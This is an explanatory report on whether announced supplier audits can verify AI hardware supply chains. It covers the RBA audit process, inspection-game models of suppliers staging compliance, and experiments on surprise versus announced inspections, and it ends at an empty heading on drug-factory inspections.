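# Can announced supplier audits verify AI hardware supply chains?

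## What supplier audits are and what they are asked to verify

A supplier audit checks whether a business does what it has promised its customers or what the law requires. An auditor reads the supplier's records, usually visits its premises, talks to managers and workers, and writes a report for whoever ordered the audit. Retailers, electronics brands and governments all use audits because they cannot keep staff in every factory and warehouse they depend on. Makers, buyers and hosts of artificial intelligence (AI) chips face audits covering labour standards, metal sourcing, chip security and compliance with export controls. Many of these audits rely on documents alone, or on visits whose date the supplier has agreed to. It is unclear how much they can establish about a supplier with something to hide, and this depends a good deal on what the auditor is looking for.

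### From the smelter to the AI developer

The metals in an AI server enter the supply chain at smelters, which refine ore from many mines into tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold. Chemical companies turn some of that metal into materials for chip-making. Tungsten, for instance, reaches a chip plant as a gas, which the plant uses to deposit the metal plugs that connect transistors to their wiring. Other firms grow silicon crystals and slice them into wafers. A chip plant, or fab, builds the processor's circuits on these wafers in hundreds of steps, while a memory maker produces stacks of memory chips in its own plants. A packaging plant joins processor and memory into one unit. The chip's designer, which often owns no fab, sells that unit to a server assembler. A cloud provider then installs the finished servers in its data centres and rents out computing time on them.

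A supplier's tier is its distance from the buyer. Tier 1 sells to the buyer, tier 2 sells to tier 1, and so on. The chain for an AI developer that rents its computing power looks roughly like this.

| Supplier | What it sells on | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Computing time | 1 |
| Server assembler | Finished servers | 2 |
| Chip designer | Packaged processors | 3 |
| Fab, memory maker, packaging plant | Processed wafers, memory stacks, packaging work | 4 |
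| Wafer and chemical makers | Blank wafers, gases, solder and other materials | 5 |
| Smelter | Refined metal | 6 |

A supplier's tier number depends on the supply route and on who buys the servers. The same tin smelter can be at tier 6 through the solder inside a chip package and at tier 4 through the solder that the server assembler buys for its circuit boards. If a developer buys its own servers, every manufacturer is one tier closer. In either case, the developer has a contract only with tier 1. All the others are sub-suppliers, and the developer knows about them only through somebody else's checks.

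### Kinds of audit

In a desk audit, the auditor works from documents, questionnaires, certificates or video without visiting the site. An announced audit is an on-site visit whose date the supplier knows beforehand. In a semi-announced audit, the supplier knows the window of days or weeks in which the visit will happen, but not the exact day. An unannounced audit comes without warning.

The electronics industry uses some of these words more loosely. Its main body for supplier conduct is the Responsible Business Alliance (RBA), a coalition founded in 2004 by a group of leading electronics companies. The RBA runs a shared audit scheme, the Validated Assessment Program (VAP). *RBA VAP Definitions* (2024) defines a semi-announced audit as one that takes place within 90 days of the first communication with the facility, and an unannounced audit as one that takes place within 180 days, with the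 exact dates undisclosed in both cases. A factory awaiting an "unannounced" audit may well know that somebody is coming within half a year, so in the ordinary sense of the word the audit is only semi-announced. The glossary also covers remote audits over a live video link and "desktop" reviews of corrections, both of which are desk audits.

Audits also differ in who carries them out. The customer itself carries out a second-party audit, and an outside firm carries out a third-party audit. These terms do not specify who the client is. The Alliance recognises "customer-managed" audits, which a customer pays for and oversees, and "auditee-managed" audits, which the inspected company pays for and oversees at its own site. It does not endorse the reports of either. Bureau Veritas' *RBA Audit*, a sales page from one of the inspection companies, states that both kinds require an approved outside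 firm and the complete VAP protocol. The company under inspection can therefore be the paying client of a third-party audit.

### Four claims and the traces they leave

Supplier audits in electronics mostly address whether a factory treats its workers properly. On forced labour, the Responsible Business Alliance's *RBA VAP Operations Manual* (2023), an earlier edition of the scheme's rules, has auditors check for entry and exit records for the site and dormitory, personnel files, payroll free of prohibited recruitment fees, and notice periods of a month at most. Auditors also draw on site observations and interviews with managers and workers. Much of the conduct they are checking leaves no lasting physical object to inspect. Someone can unlock a fire door in a second. An hour of unpaid overtime survives in the time records and the worker's memory, but the employer keeps the records and has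 power over the worker.

A claim about mineral origin might be that a metal did not come from a mine controlled by an armed group. The evidence is mostly paperwork, including tags on sacks of ore, purchase and transport records, and the smelter's ledger of ore received and metal shipped. Ore also carries a chemical signature of its deposit, which a laboratory can compare with samples from known mines. But smelting blends ore from many places and largely erases that signature, so anyone further down the chain has to trust the paperwork.

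Chip integrity means that the chip in the server is genuine, matches its designer's specification and has no added or altered circuits. The evidence is physical and stays in the chip. A laboratory can test the chip electrically, or destroy it by stripping it layer by layer to compare images of its circuits with the design files. The supporting documents are production-lot numbers, test results and records of who held the part and when. A tour of the fab adds very little, because an auditor cannot see a changed circuit a few nanometres wide.

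Audits of end use examine the buyer and the host, downstream in the supply chain, because an exporter or a government wants to know who ends up with the hardware and what they do with it. A government's visit for this purpose, before or after shipment, is called an end-use check. The paper trace consists of licences, invoices, shipping documents and serial numbers. The physical trace is the server itself, in a particular building. An inspector who reads the server's serial number has good evidence of where it is that day, but the owner can move it the next morning.

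The VAP covers working conditions at length. Its rules include a heading on responsible sourcing of minerals, but an auditor at an assembly plant can examine only the company's purchasing policies and documents, not the ore. No heading in the 2023 manual concerns whether a chip matches its design or where a finished server goes, so a good VAP result is not evidence on either point, even if the audit was done well.

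### A VAP audit from request to closure

The Responsible Business Alliance's guide for facilities, *VAP Audit Process*, requires a facility to have completed a self-assessment questionnaire within the past year before an audit can be requested. The facility, the Alliance or a member company that buys from the facility can then request the audit, and whoever does so names the party that will pay. The facility signs an agreement to take part and a list of the member companies that may see the report. The Alliance works out how many auditor-days are needed, invites bids from approved firms and chooses one, so the facility does not pick its own auditor. The facility also signs another agreement that sets out the cost and confirms the final dates.

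The Responsible Business Alliance's *Profile* of the full assessment, which contains version 8.0.3 of the VAP standard, permits booking audits up to nine months ahead. Three to ten days before the visit, auditors and management meet to discuss the agenda, the exact time of arrival, translation for worker interviews and the documents that must be ready.

A typical visit lasts two to five days. After an opening meeting, the team tours the facility for about 30 minutes. The auditor for environment, health and safety then spends four to eight hours inspecting workstations, chemical stores, fire equipment, canteens and dormitories. Other auditors review working-hour records, permits, training files and policies. Most records must go back at least 12 months, and payroll records 24. The Alliance cancels the audit if the requested documents are not ready by lunchtime on the first day. The facility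 must provide any records requested later within 24 hours or by noon on the last day, whichever comes first.

Under the rules, the facility fills in the working-hours template only after the auditors have chosen their sample of workers, which leaves it less room to prepare. The interviews are more open to preparation. Auditors select the workers and question them in private, with no manager or observer in the room, and the Alliance penalises auditors who break confidentiality. But the facility schedules the interviews. An individual interview lasts about ten minutes and a group interview about twenty, which gives a migrant worker little time to decide whether to trust the auditor. The interviews also mainly cover production and hourly staff. "Professional employees", who in a fab include many of the engineers, are outside the scope.

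Auditors grade each finding as priority, major or minor. A priority finding involves imminent danger to life, the site or the environment, or an egregious ethical breach. A major finding is a breach of law, a systemic failure, or a problem that affects at least 20% of the sample. A minor finding is an isolated problem or one that affects a smaller share of the sample. Managers hear the preliminary findings at a meeting each evening and can offer further evidence. After the visit, they can comment on the draft report, and an outside quality manager reviews it. The facility may also appeal. Facilities receive an overall score of up to 200. The Responsible Business Alliance's *Scheme*, which describes the programme and the rules for its auditors, sets minimum scores of 160 for silver recognition, 180 for gold and 200 for platinum, and the facility must also close the corresponding findings.

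To close most priority findings, the facility must contain the danger at once, submit a full corrective plan within seven days and pass a second assessment within 30 days. Findings about working weeks of up to 84 hours have a 180-day deadline. Major and minor findings have longer deadlines, and the facility decides whether to have auditors return to confirm the correction. Auditors can return only after at least three months, so that there is a record of the new practice. The report stays valid for two years unless the site changes substantially.

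The audited company also owns the report and decides who else may have access to it, under the terms of engagement between the Alliance and Electronics Watch, an organisation that monitors factories for public-sector buyers (Responsible Business Alliance and Electronics Watch, 2023). Some companies publish a summary. Intel's *Validated Audit Process*, for example, summarises the findings at its assembly and test plant in Malaysia. The company doesn't control access to priority findings, which the Alliance passes within 24 hours to the member companies on the facility's list, but that list will rarely include an AI developer three or four tiers away.

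The Responsible Business Alliance's *RBA 2021 Annual Report* describes an integrity programme for checking auditors, in which staff may accompany an audit without notice to the auditor, review scores unusually high for the region, and call up at least three pieces of evidence to compare with a finished report. These checks mainly address careless or corrupt auditing. An honest auditor would pass them even if the factory had improved its conduct only for the audit. A rule in the auditor guidebook could also discourage strict auditing, because an auditor can lose their approval for at least a year after three or more complaints from audited companies.

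The Responsible Business Alliance now offers the Pulse Assessment, a lighter option than its full VAP audit. Its *RBA Onsite Assessments* page describes it as a quick on-site snapshot that lets buyers reach "lower-tier suppliers", with a report in about five business days. The Alliance checks the quality of every full VAP audit but only a random sample of Pulse Assessment reports.

### Whether the VAP allows unannounced visits

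Ordinary VAP audits are announced, since the facility signs off on the dates, but there are exceptions. The Alliance's integrity programme lists semi-announced audits among its tests. A site that has priority findings on forced or child labour and seeks recognition may also face an unannounced audit over the following 12 months. "Unannounced" here presumably has the meaning given in the Alliance's glossary, which includes a 180-day window.

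The RBA conducts unannounced visits under a separate process, called an "investigation", in response to an allegation of serious abuse from a member or another credible source. It has no agreement with the facility in these cases, so it relies on a member company whose contract with the supplier already permits unannounced audits. The RBA usually pays for the investigation, and it owns the report. This reverses the usual arrangements for payment, access and notice, but an investigation requires both an allegation and a member with such a contract.

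### Why suppliers get notice

Some of the reasons for announcing audits in advance are practical. Fabs keep the air in their clean rooms almost free of particles, and a visitor who enters without the proper suit and instruction can spoil wafers. Fabs also hold toxic and flammable gases. VAP rules therefore require the facility to brief auditors on safety and give them protective equipment.

Trade secrets are another reason for advance notice. A fab's process steps are among its most valuable property, and it also holds its customers' designs. The Alliance lets a facility close confidential areas to auditors if the customers' head offices confirm the need in writing, though auditors may still interview workers from those areas. Auditors also need permission to take photographs. An audit that covers wages, chemical storage and business ethics requires people who can answer for each, records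 that may sit in several departments, and interpreters for the workers' languages. If the payroll manager is on leave when the auditors arrive, they may waste an expensive trip.

These are good reasons to settle many details in advance, but weaker reasons to tell the supplier the exact date. The customer and supplier can agree on confidentiality terms, safety training and off-limits areas once, in the contract, and working-hour records should exist on any date. Staff absences are harder to deal with, and announcing a window of a few weeks instead of a date only partly helps.

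Suppliers use the notice period to prepare. GlobalFoundries, a chip maker with fabs in the United States, Germany and Singapore, describes starting months ahead, with weekly meetings to identify gaps, internal audits, and work to organize documents for the auditors. The company reports perfect scores in three of its four latest VAP audits. Its account is promotional, and nothing in it suggests anything other than diligent preparation, but a dishonest supplier has the same months to prepare.

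### Verifying a practice and improving it

Whether that preparation is a defect depends on whether the audit is meant to verify what the supplier normally does or to improve what it does afterwards. The VAP pursues both aims, but the Alliance describes the primary value of an on-site assessment as correcting problems rather than identifying them. Advance notice does not hinder correction and may help it. If a factory replaces its missing machine guards the week before the auditors arrive and leaves them in place, the workers are safer and the audit has served that purpose, even though the report will not record that the guards were missing.

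The same episode is a failure for a buyer who wanted to know how the factory ran in the months before. The report describes a condition that the announcement produced, and the buyer cannot tell whether the guards will still be there in the spring. The Alliance concedes part of this in a footnote to its recognition rules, where it calls an audit a snapshot and says it does not guarantee that a site is without issues.

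Giving suppliers notice as a way to help them improve is reasonable for fire safety or working hours, where many fall short through ignorance or poor management. The reasoning is much weaker for chip integrity and end use, where the concern is that someone will deliberately tamper with a chip or divert a server. A corrective action plan would not help with deliberate wrongdoing, and a few weeks' warning mostly gives the person responsible time to get the records and premises in order.

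## What formal models predict about notice and evasion

Formal models can show when a supplier would gain from deceiving its auditors and which features of an audit change that, but they cannot show how often suppliers do it. The relevant branch of game theory, the study of inspection games, grew out of arms control. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector verifies that another party is keeping to a legal obligation, such as a treaty, which that party may have an interest in violating. The analyst looks for an inspection scheme that makes legal behaviour the better choice for that party. A buyer auditing a supplier is in much the same position as the inspector, with a contract in place of the treaty.

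### A supplier's choice, with and without notice

Suppose a supplier can comply, violate openly, or violate and stage. Staging means arranging premises, goods or records so that the auditor sees something other than normal practice. All the numbers here are invented. Violating earns the supplier 10. If the auditor catches the violation, the supplier loses 100, mostly in cancelled business. The detection rate, the probability that an audit finds an existing violation, is 0.5 for an open violation and 0.05 for a staged one. Staging costs 2. The audit is certain to happen, and for now we assume that a compliant supplier always passes.

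| Choice | Gain | Cost of staging | Expected loss | Net result | Net result if the loss doubles to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Violate openly | 10 | 0 | 50 | −40 | −90 |
| Violate and stage | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | −2 |

Staging takes time, so a supplier without notice has only the first two choices. The expected loss of 50 exceeds the gain of 10, so the supplier complies. With notice, violating and staging costs 7 in total and leaves a profit of 3. The announcement alone makes violation profitable, since the supplier's honesty and the auditor's skill are unchanged.

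Doubling the loss to 200 restores compliance, because a staged violation now costs 12. The break-even loss is 160 with notice and 20 without it, so a buyer who announces audits needs a penalty eight times as large to get the same behaviour.

Even that holds only if the supplier cannot improve its staging. More elaborate staging might cost 7 and cut the detection rate to 0.01. When the loss is 100, it leaves a profit of 2, so the supplier prefers cheap staging. When the loss is 200, it leaves a profit of 1, which beats both cheap staging and compliance. The supplier therefore responds to the heavier penalty by switching to the more elaborate staging.

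A single buyer may also be unable to impose a loss large enough to deter a supplier. If a supplier has four customers, each worth 50 to it, losing one does not outweigh the profit from a staged violation, but losing all four does. UCLA Anderson Review describes a theoretical model by Felipe Caro and three co-authors in which buyers who audit and penalise suppliers as a group get more compliance and higher profits than buyers acting alone.

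How much a semi-announced audit helps depends on the kind of staging. A supplier that cuts overtime or keeps certain workers off the site must continue until the auditors arrive. At 2 a week, this would cost about 26 over a 90-day window, more than the violation earns. But forging a set of records costs the same whenever the auditors come.

The size of the gain matters too. If violating earned 60 instead of 10, the supplier would violate even if audits were unannounced, since the expected loss is only 50. Someone diverting scarce, export-controlled servers could be in that position, in which case a surprise visit with a detection rate of 0.5 would not deter them.

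### What a clean report tells the buyer

*Motivating Supplier Social Responsibility under Incomplete Visibility*, by Kraft, Valdés and Zheng, treats an audit report as a signal about something only the supplier knows. The buyer starts with a belief about the supplier and uses Bayes' rule to update it after seeing the report. If the report is clean, the updated belief is the buyer's estimate of how likely the supplier is to be violating anyway.

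Take 1,000 suppliers, again with invented figures. 20% of them violate, and 95% of the compliant ones pass, while the other 5% fail through an auditor's mistake or a misplaced document. That makes 760 clean reports from compliant suppliers. At a detection rate of 10%, auditors catch 20 of the 200 violators and pass the other 180. The buyer then sees 940 clean reports, of which 180, or 19%, belong to violators. For a detection rate d, the rule is:

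Chance of violation after a clean report = 0.2 × (1 − d) / (0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8 × 0.95)

| Detection rate | Violators among suppliers that pass | Violators among suppliers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 19% | 33% |
| 60% | 9.5% | 75% |
| 80% | 5% | 80% |

Before the audit, the buyer put the chance of violation at 20%. If the audit has a 10% detection rate, a clean report barely changes that estimate, while at a 60% detection rate it roughly halves it. At 5%, the rate for staged violations in the game above, a clean report provides no evidence of compliance, because violators and compliant suppliers pass equally often.

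The same 5% error rate also makes the doubled penalty ineffective. If honest suppliers and staged violators both fail 5% of the time, they face the same expected loss, so violating and staging beats complying by 8 however large the penalty. Deterrence depends on how much more likely a supplier is to fail as a violator than as an honest firm. Penalizing honest failures has other drawbacks. According to a Georgia Tech research summary on supplier transparency, publishing the names of suppliers that fail may keep away responsible firms that are unsure whether they would pass.

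A second clean report helps only if it is independent of the first. Two clean reports from independent audits, each with a 60% detection rate, would lower the chance of a violation to about 4%. If both auditors are fooled by the same forged payroll, the second report adds almost nothing.

A buyer also needs to know whether an audit took place. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a model of inspectors and firms, distinguishes between no audit, an audit without a finding, and a detected violation. A supplier missing from a published list of violations may have passed an audit or may not have been audited. If it was not audited, the buyer should still put the chance of violation at 20%.

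### When more auditing produces more hiding

So far the detection rate has been a fixed number, but a supplier can respond to a stricter audit by hiding more. Plambeck and Taylor (2016) model this response in *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit*. The supplier divides its effort between care, which makes its facility less likely to cause serious harm, and hiding, which makes an auditor less likely to notice a problem. At the same time, the buyer chooses how hard to audit. For both firms, each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. A supplier that fails the audit loses the order, because the buyer expects to lose more from an unsafe facility than the order is worth.

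In this model, an audit finds a problem only if the facility is unsafe, the auditor looks hard enough and the supplier fails to hide the problem. Harder auditing therefore makes both care and hiding more valuable to the supplier. But the two are substitutes, because a supplier that hides problems well has less to fear from being unsafe and so less reason to take care. If hiding increases fast enough as the buyer audits harder, the audit's real detection rate falls, and so does the supplier's care.

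The table shows this for an invented case in which an order is worth 100 to the supplier. Making the facility safe with probability r costs 100r², and hiding a problem with probability h costs 50h². The supplier bears none of the cost of an accident.

| Chance that the audit finds an unhidden problem | Chance that hiding works | Real detection rate | Chance that the facility is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
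| 30% | 27% | 22% | 11% |
| 60% | 51% | 29% | 15% |
| 90% | 83% | 15% | 8% |

From the first row to the second, auditing works as the buyer hopes, but from the second to the third it backfires. With these cost curves, auditing starts to backfire when hiding works half the time. For other curves, that point depends on how steeply the cost of hiding rises, but *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* shows that auditing backfires whenever the supplier is likely to hide successfully.

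By the same logic, where auditing backfires, cutting the supplier's margin leads it to take more care, because it has less reason to use deception to protect a less valuable order. This contradicts the common advice to pay suppliers well so that they have something to lose. In the third row of the table, cutting the value of the order by a third would raise the chance of a safe facility from 8% to 15%.

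Penalties can also lead suppliers to take less care. In one of Plambeck and Taylor's numerical examples, a supplier has to pay a penalty for causing harm. The buyer, now less exposed, cuts its auditing effort from 0.62 to 0.38, and the supplier's care falls from 0.36 to 0.28. In another, the buyer drops any supplier it catches hiding something. Hiding falls from 0.93 to 0.71, but the buyer audits about four times as hard and care falls slightly, from 0.100 to 0.095. Plambeck and Taylor chose these examples to show what can happen, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often it does.

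More auditing does increase care when hiding is expensive enough. If hiding costs twice as much in the invented case, the chance of a safe facility rises from 23% at the middle level of auditing to 31% at the highest. More auditing makes no difference when a supplier has no liability of its own and a fixed budget to split between care and hiding. The supplier will choose the split most likely to get it through an audit, and that split is the same however often the buyer audits.

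A Newswise summary of an earlier version of the paper gives examples of what Taylor means by hiding: software that produces two sets of reports, concealed wastewater pipes, and managers who coach or intimidate workers. His proposals include worker hotlines and help with production scheduling, to make compliance cheaper and deception more expensive.

Plambeck and Taylor's model has no notice period, but a few weeks' warning makes hiding easier, so an announced audit is more likely than a surprise one to be in the range where extra auditing backfires. We don't know how many real suppliers are in that range. Plambeck and Taylor think such suppliers are common or becoming more common, but they describe their evidence as anecdotal.

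### Random dates and published odds

Buyers cannot audit every supplier all the time, and in the first game they do not need to. If audits are unannounced, a supplier that would gain 10 by not complying, but would expect to lose 50 if audited, will comply when the chance of an audit is at least 20%. This holds only if the supplier cannot predict when the auditors will come.

That rate is hard to maintain. Suppose an audit costs the buyer 3 and an undetected violation costs it 30, while detecting the violation avoids that cost. If every supplier complies, the buyer has no reason to spend 3 on an audit, but once it stops auditing, suppliers have no reason to comply. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) notes that such games typically have a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random with set probabilities. In this example, the buyer audits 20% of the time and the supplier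 violates 20% of the time, at an expected cost to the buyer of 6 per period.

The buyer can do much better by committing in advance to how often it will audit. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) uses the term "leadership" for a game in which the inspector announces a strategy and is bound by it. If the buyer publicly commits to auditing slightly more than 20% of the time, the supplier's best response is to always comply, and the buyer's cost falls from 6 to about 0.6. The buyer therefore benefits from announcing the probability of an audit, but not its date. The commitment has to be firm, because the buyer will be paying to audit suppliers it expects to be compliant and will be tempted to skip those audits.

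A buyer with a limited number of audits must also decide when to use them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends a classic game by Dresher in which an inspector must spread a few inspections over many periods. In a small version, a supplier wants to violate once in two half-years, and the buyer can conduct one audit, which always catches a violation in progress. The supplier scores 1 for getting away with it and −1 for getting caught.

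If the supplier knows the audit date, it violates in the other half-year and scores 1. If the buyer picks the half-year by coin toss, the supplier does best to wait, violating only if the audit comes in the first half-year, and averages 0.5. The buyer does best to audit in the first half-year with a probability of one third, which holds the supplier's average to one third whether it waits or violates at once. The buyer favors the second half-year because an audit still to come deters the supplier, which can violate safely once the audit is over. The buyer can plan this without knowing how many violations the supplier intends or what they are worth, because neither affects the best inspection strategy in this family of games.

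Suppliers can still prepare for an unannounced audit if they can predict its timing. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, by Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, finds that US nursing homes reduce their effort after an unannounced inspection and increase it as the next one approaches, because the visits follow a predictable schedule. A factory whose VAP report is valid for two years can time its effort in the same way.

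Random timing is not always best, even in theory. *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities* (Wang, de Véricourt and Sun, 2024) models a supplier that discovers a problem, such as a failing sub-supplier, and can report it, fix it quietly or conceal it. The buyer's best policy is to share the cost of repair with a supplier that reports the problem. If concealment always works and costs 2, a supplier that reports will pay at most 2 towards the repair, so the buyer has to cover the rest. The supplier's share starts low and rises over time. When it reaches the cost of concealment, the buyer audits after a random delay, and if the audit finds nothing, the cycle starts again.

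Wang and colleagues find that a fixed schedule is better only when concealment is expensive and unreliable and the supplier cannot afford to fix the problem alone. A small factory with an unsafe building might meet these conditions, but a supplier that can cheaply forge its records does not.

### Suppliers beyond the first tier

These games have one buyer and one supplier, whereas an AI developer may be six tiers away from a smelter. *Managing Social Responsibility in Multitier Supply Chains* (Huang, Song and Swinney, 2022) models a chain with a buyer, a tier 1 supplier and a tier 2 supplier. A violation at tier 2 harms all three firms, and each of them can spend money on making tier 2 more responsible. The model is about which of them does so, and how pressure from consumers, campaigners and governments changes the outcome.

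In an invented example, preventing a violation at tier 2 costs 6, while the violation would cost the buyer 5, the tier 1 supplier 4 and the tier 2 supplier 1. Together they would avoid a loss of 10 by spending 6, but none of them would save money by paying alone. If a public campaign raised the buyer's expected loss to 7, the buyer would have reason to pay the full 6, and the tier 1 supplier would benefit without paying.

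Information also gets lost as it passes up the supply chain. Suppose that a materials maker at tier 5 audits a smelter at tier 6 and detects 60% of violations, and that each firm reports bad news to its own customer 80% of the time. The news must be passed on five times to reach the developer, so the developer hears of only about 20% of violations. By the earlier calculation, if the developer heard of no violation, there would still be a 17% chance that one had occurred.

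A supplier can exploit the gap between tiers by moving work to a site the buyer does not know about, and Plambeck and Taylor note that their results also apply to unauthorised subcontracting. Wang and colleagues describe how Quaker Pet Group, a large Walmart supplier, realised that one of its own suppliers would not pass Walmart's inspections and falsified its order forms to show that the goods came from a certified factory. Even an unannounced audit of that factory could have found nothing wrong.

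### Miscalculation, leaks and buyers who prefer not to know

All these models assume that suppliers calculate correctly. In the first game, a supplier with notice violates if it believes the chance of detection after staging is below 8%, and otherwise complies. Few managers could tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance, so a frightened supplier may comply when violating would be in its interest, and an overconfident one may violate and get caught. Experience reduces such errors. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), a field experiment on illegal fish sales in Chile, found that hiding was about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable visits as under the other schedules, evidently because vendors learned the pattern.

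Other suppliers break rules without knowing it. They will not stage anything, so an announced audit can catch them as easily as a surprise one. Suppose that half of the 200 violators in the earlier example are careless, with a detection rate of 50%, and half are staging, with a rate of 5%. After an announced audit, 50 careless violators and 95 staging ones would have clean reports. Announced audits would thus remove many of the careless suppliers, and most of the remaining violators would be deliberate.

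People who know that an audit was staged may also expose it. In Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021), interviewees from nearly 20 garment factories and spinning mills in India, Malaysia and Myanmar described employers and recruiters falsifying documents, coaching workers to lie and hiding workers who appeared to be employed unlawfully. In the invented game, a chance of just over 3% that the deception is exposed after the audit would make staging unprofitable. If each person who knows has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it, the total risk is almost 5% with 50 people and about 1% with ten. Leaks are therefore a better safeguard where a supplier has to coach a whole workforce than where two or three managers can falsify a shipping record.

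However, raising the penalty may reduce the chance of exposure through leaks, because a larger loss for the supplier gives its workers more reason to keep quiet. Some workers in Transparentem's investigations feared that buyers would cancel, which would threaten their jobs.

The weakest assumption may be that the buyer wants to find violations. In *Social Responsibility Auditing in Supply Chain Networks*, Zhang, Aydin and Parker (2019) model a buyer that suffers damage only if the media, a regulator or a campaign group exposes a violation. If a supplier fails an audit, the buyer must pay to fix the violation or drop the supplier, and both are costly. Suppose a violation has a 5% chance of being exposed, exposure would cost the buyer 100, and fixing the violation would cost 8. Not knowing about the violation would cost the buyer 5 on average, which is less than fixing it, so the buyer would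 not want an effective audit even if the audit were free.

Ignorance is also a useful defence after a disaster. When the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,129 people, the major brands with production there said they had not placed orders with its factories, as Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recount in *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?*. Buyers have less reason to stay ignorant if exposure becomes more likely, or if a court or regulator holds them responsible for what they could have found out. Until then, a buyer that mainly wants a clean report has a reason to give its suppliers plenty of notice.

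## What experiments show about notice and auditors' incentives

Researchers need to compare similar sites, some warned and some not, to estimate how many more violations auditors find when they arrive unexpectedly. Ordinary inspection records can mislead because inspectors may save surprise visits for sites they already suspect. Researchers can instead assign warnings at random, or use a natural experiment, in which an accident of scheduling or policy determines which sites are warned. In a natural experiment, they must also show that the accident was unrelated to each site's compliance.

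### A hospital trial in which notice made little difference

The most direct test took place in Danish public hospitals between August 2014 and March 2015. The hospitals went through accreditation, in which outside surveyors check a hospital against a set of standards. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports the trial. The researchers invited all 30 public hospitals, and of the 23 that agreed, they randomly assigned 12 to an unannounced survey and 11 to an announced one.

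Every hospital received a date for a meeting with the surveyors, and its managers had reason to expect the survey over the two days before that meeting. The surveyors came on those days in the announced group and about three months earlier in the unannounced group. Working in pairs of one doctor and one nurse, they rated hospital departments on 113 indicators.

Ehlers and colleagues expected about 5% of ratings to fall short of full compliance in announced surveys and 10% in unannounced ones. Across 16,202 ratings, the actual figures were 3.5% and 4.0%. After adjustment, non-compliance was 0.6 percentage points higher in unannounced surveys, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 points lower to 2.5 points higher. There was no significant difference on critical patient-safety standards either.

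This is weaker evidence against surprise visits than it looks, because the hospitals had little reason to stage anything. The organisers had agreed not to publish the results or let them affect accreditation. In the game from the previous section, this sets the loss from a failed audit at zero, and a supplier facing no loss would not stage anything. Ehlers and colleagues also heard rumours that managers did nothing on purpose, out of irritation with the paperwork, but could not confirm them. The irritation itself was real. According to *Attitudes towards accreditation among hospital employees in Denmark* (2017), negative attitudes led the government to abolish accreditation in 2015.

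The estimate is also imprecise in proportional terms. Surveyors found so few failures in the announced group that an increase of 2.5 percentage points would mean about 70% more failures. The trial is therefore consistent with surprise having no effect and with it having a large one. The estimate is imprecise partly because ratings from the same hospital were much more alike than the researchers had planned for, so 700 ratings from one hospital provided much less information than 700 independent ones.

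In the trial, surveyors who arrived unannounced reported no shortage of time, records or staff, and managers and employees responded well. Hospitals, like fabs, have hazardous areas and busy specialists, so this weakens the argument that a complicated site needs to know the exact date of an audit in advance.

After a trial in 2017, Australia, by contrast, made short-notice assessments mandatory for all hospitals, with perhaps 48 hours' warning, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, the protocol for a study of the new system.

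### What a kitchen can fix before the inspector reaches it

Unlike the Danish surveys, restaurant inspections have consequences. In Las Vegas, a restaurant must display its latest hygiene grade at the entrance and is closed if it gets more than 40 demerits. Inspections are unannounced, but an inspector often checks several restaurants in the same casino or shopping mall in one visit, so those after the first can hear that an inspector is in the building.

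*Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) used this accident to compare the same restaurant on days when it was inspected first and days when it was inspected later. It covers 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants from 2014 to early 2020. Restaurants inspected later had an average of 84 minutes to prepare.

When a restaurant was inspected first, inspectors gave it 21% more demerits and found 31% more critical violations, those most directly linked to food poisoning. They found 26% more violations of procedures that a manager can correct with a reminder, such as handwashing. For faults that nobody can fix the same day, such as bad plumbing or an infestation, the difference was 5% and statistically close to zero.

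Tired inspectors would probably miss both types of fault, so fatigue is a poor explanation for this pattern. The result also held when Makofske excluded later inspections that began more than an hour into the inspector's shift, and when he controlled for the restaurant's previous score. He checked separately for repeat visits by the same inspector because Jin and Lee found in *A Tale of Repetition* (2014) that inspectors new to a Florida restaurant tend to report 27% more violations.

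A later study, *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske 2024), examined inspections that kitchens had to book in advance. In May 2020, because of the pandemic, Maricopa County in Arizona began inspecting kitchens in hospitals, nursing homes and similar places by video call. Most other kitchens continued to get surprise visits. The study compared 619 establishments that switched to video with 13,660 that did not.

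In a video inspection, unlike a surprise visit, the kitchen has notice and the inspector has a worse view. To isolate the effect of notice, Makofske looked at five violations that inspectors test for in both formats, for example with a thermometer in refrigerated food. Inspectors found 53% fewer of these violations by video. Nearly all of that drop appeared at a kitchen's first video inspection, so managers didn't need time to learn how to take advantage of the notice. The count returned to its old level once surprise visits resumed.

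Some of the 53% could come from the video-call format. The kitchen's own manager took the readings during the call and might have steered the inspector towards the coldest refrigerator.

Makofske also found that kitchens became less careful. Compared with before the switch, inspectors found 39% fewer violations in total by video, but 25% more on the first surprise visit afterwards. By the second surprise visit, violations weighted by severity were close to their old level. Notice had hidden violations on the day of the inspection and led kitchens to commit more between inspections, as the model of a supplier's choice predicts.

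The effect of notice can be much smaller where a quick fix is difficult. Makofske describes a study by Zou of American air-pollution monitors that run only every sixth day. Near those monitors, satellite measurements showed 1.6% less pollution on monitored days. A local government can discourage some pollution for a day, but it cannot clean the air as quickly as a cook can throw out spoiled food. The Chilean fish-market experiment described earlier fits this explanation. Vendors there hid more when visits were predictable, and a vendor can put fish out of sight in moments.

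### Surprise inspections of foreign drug factories

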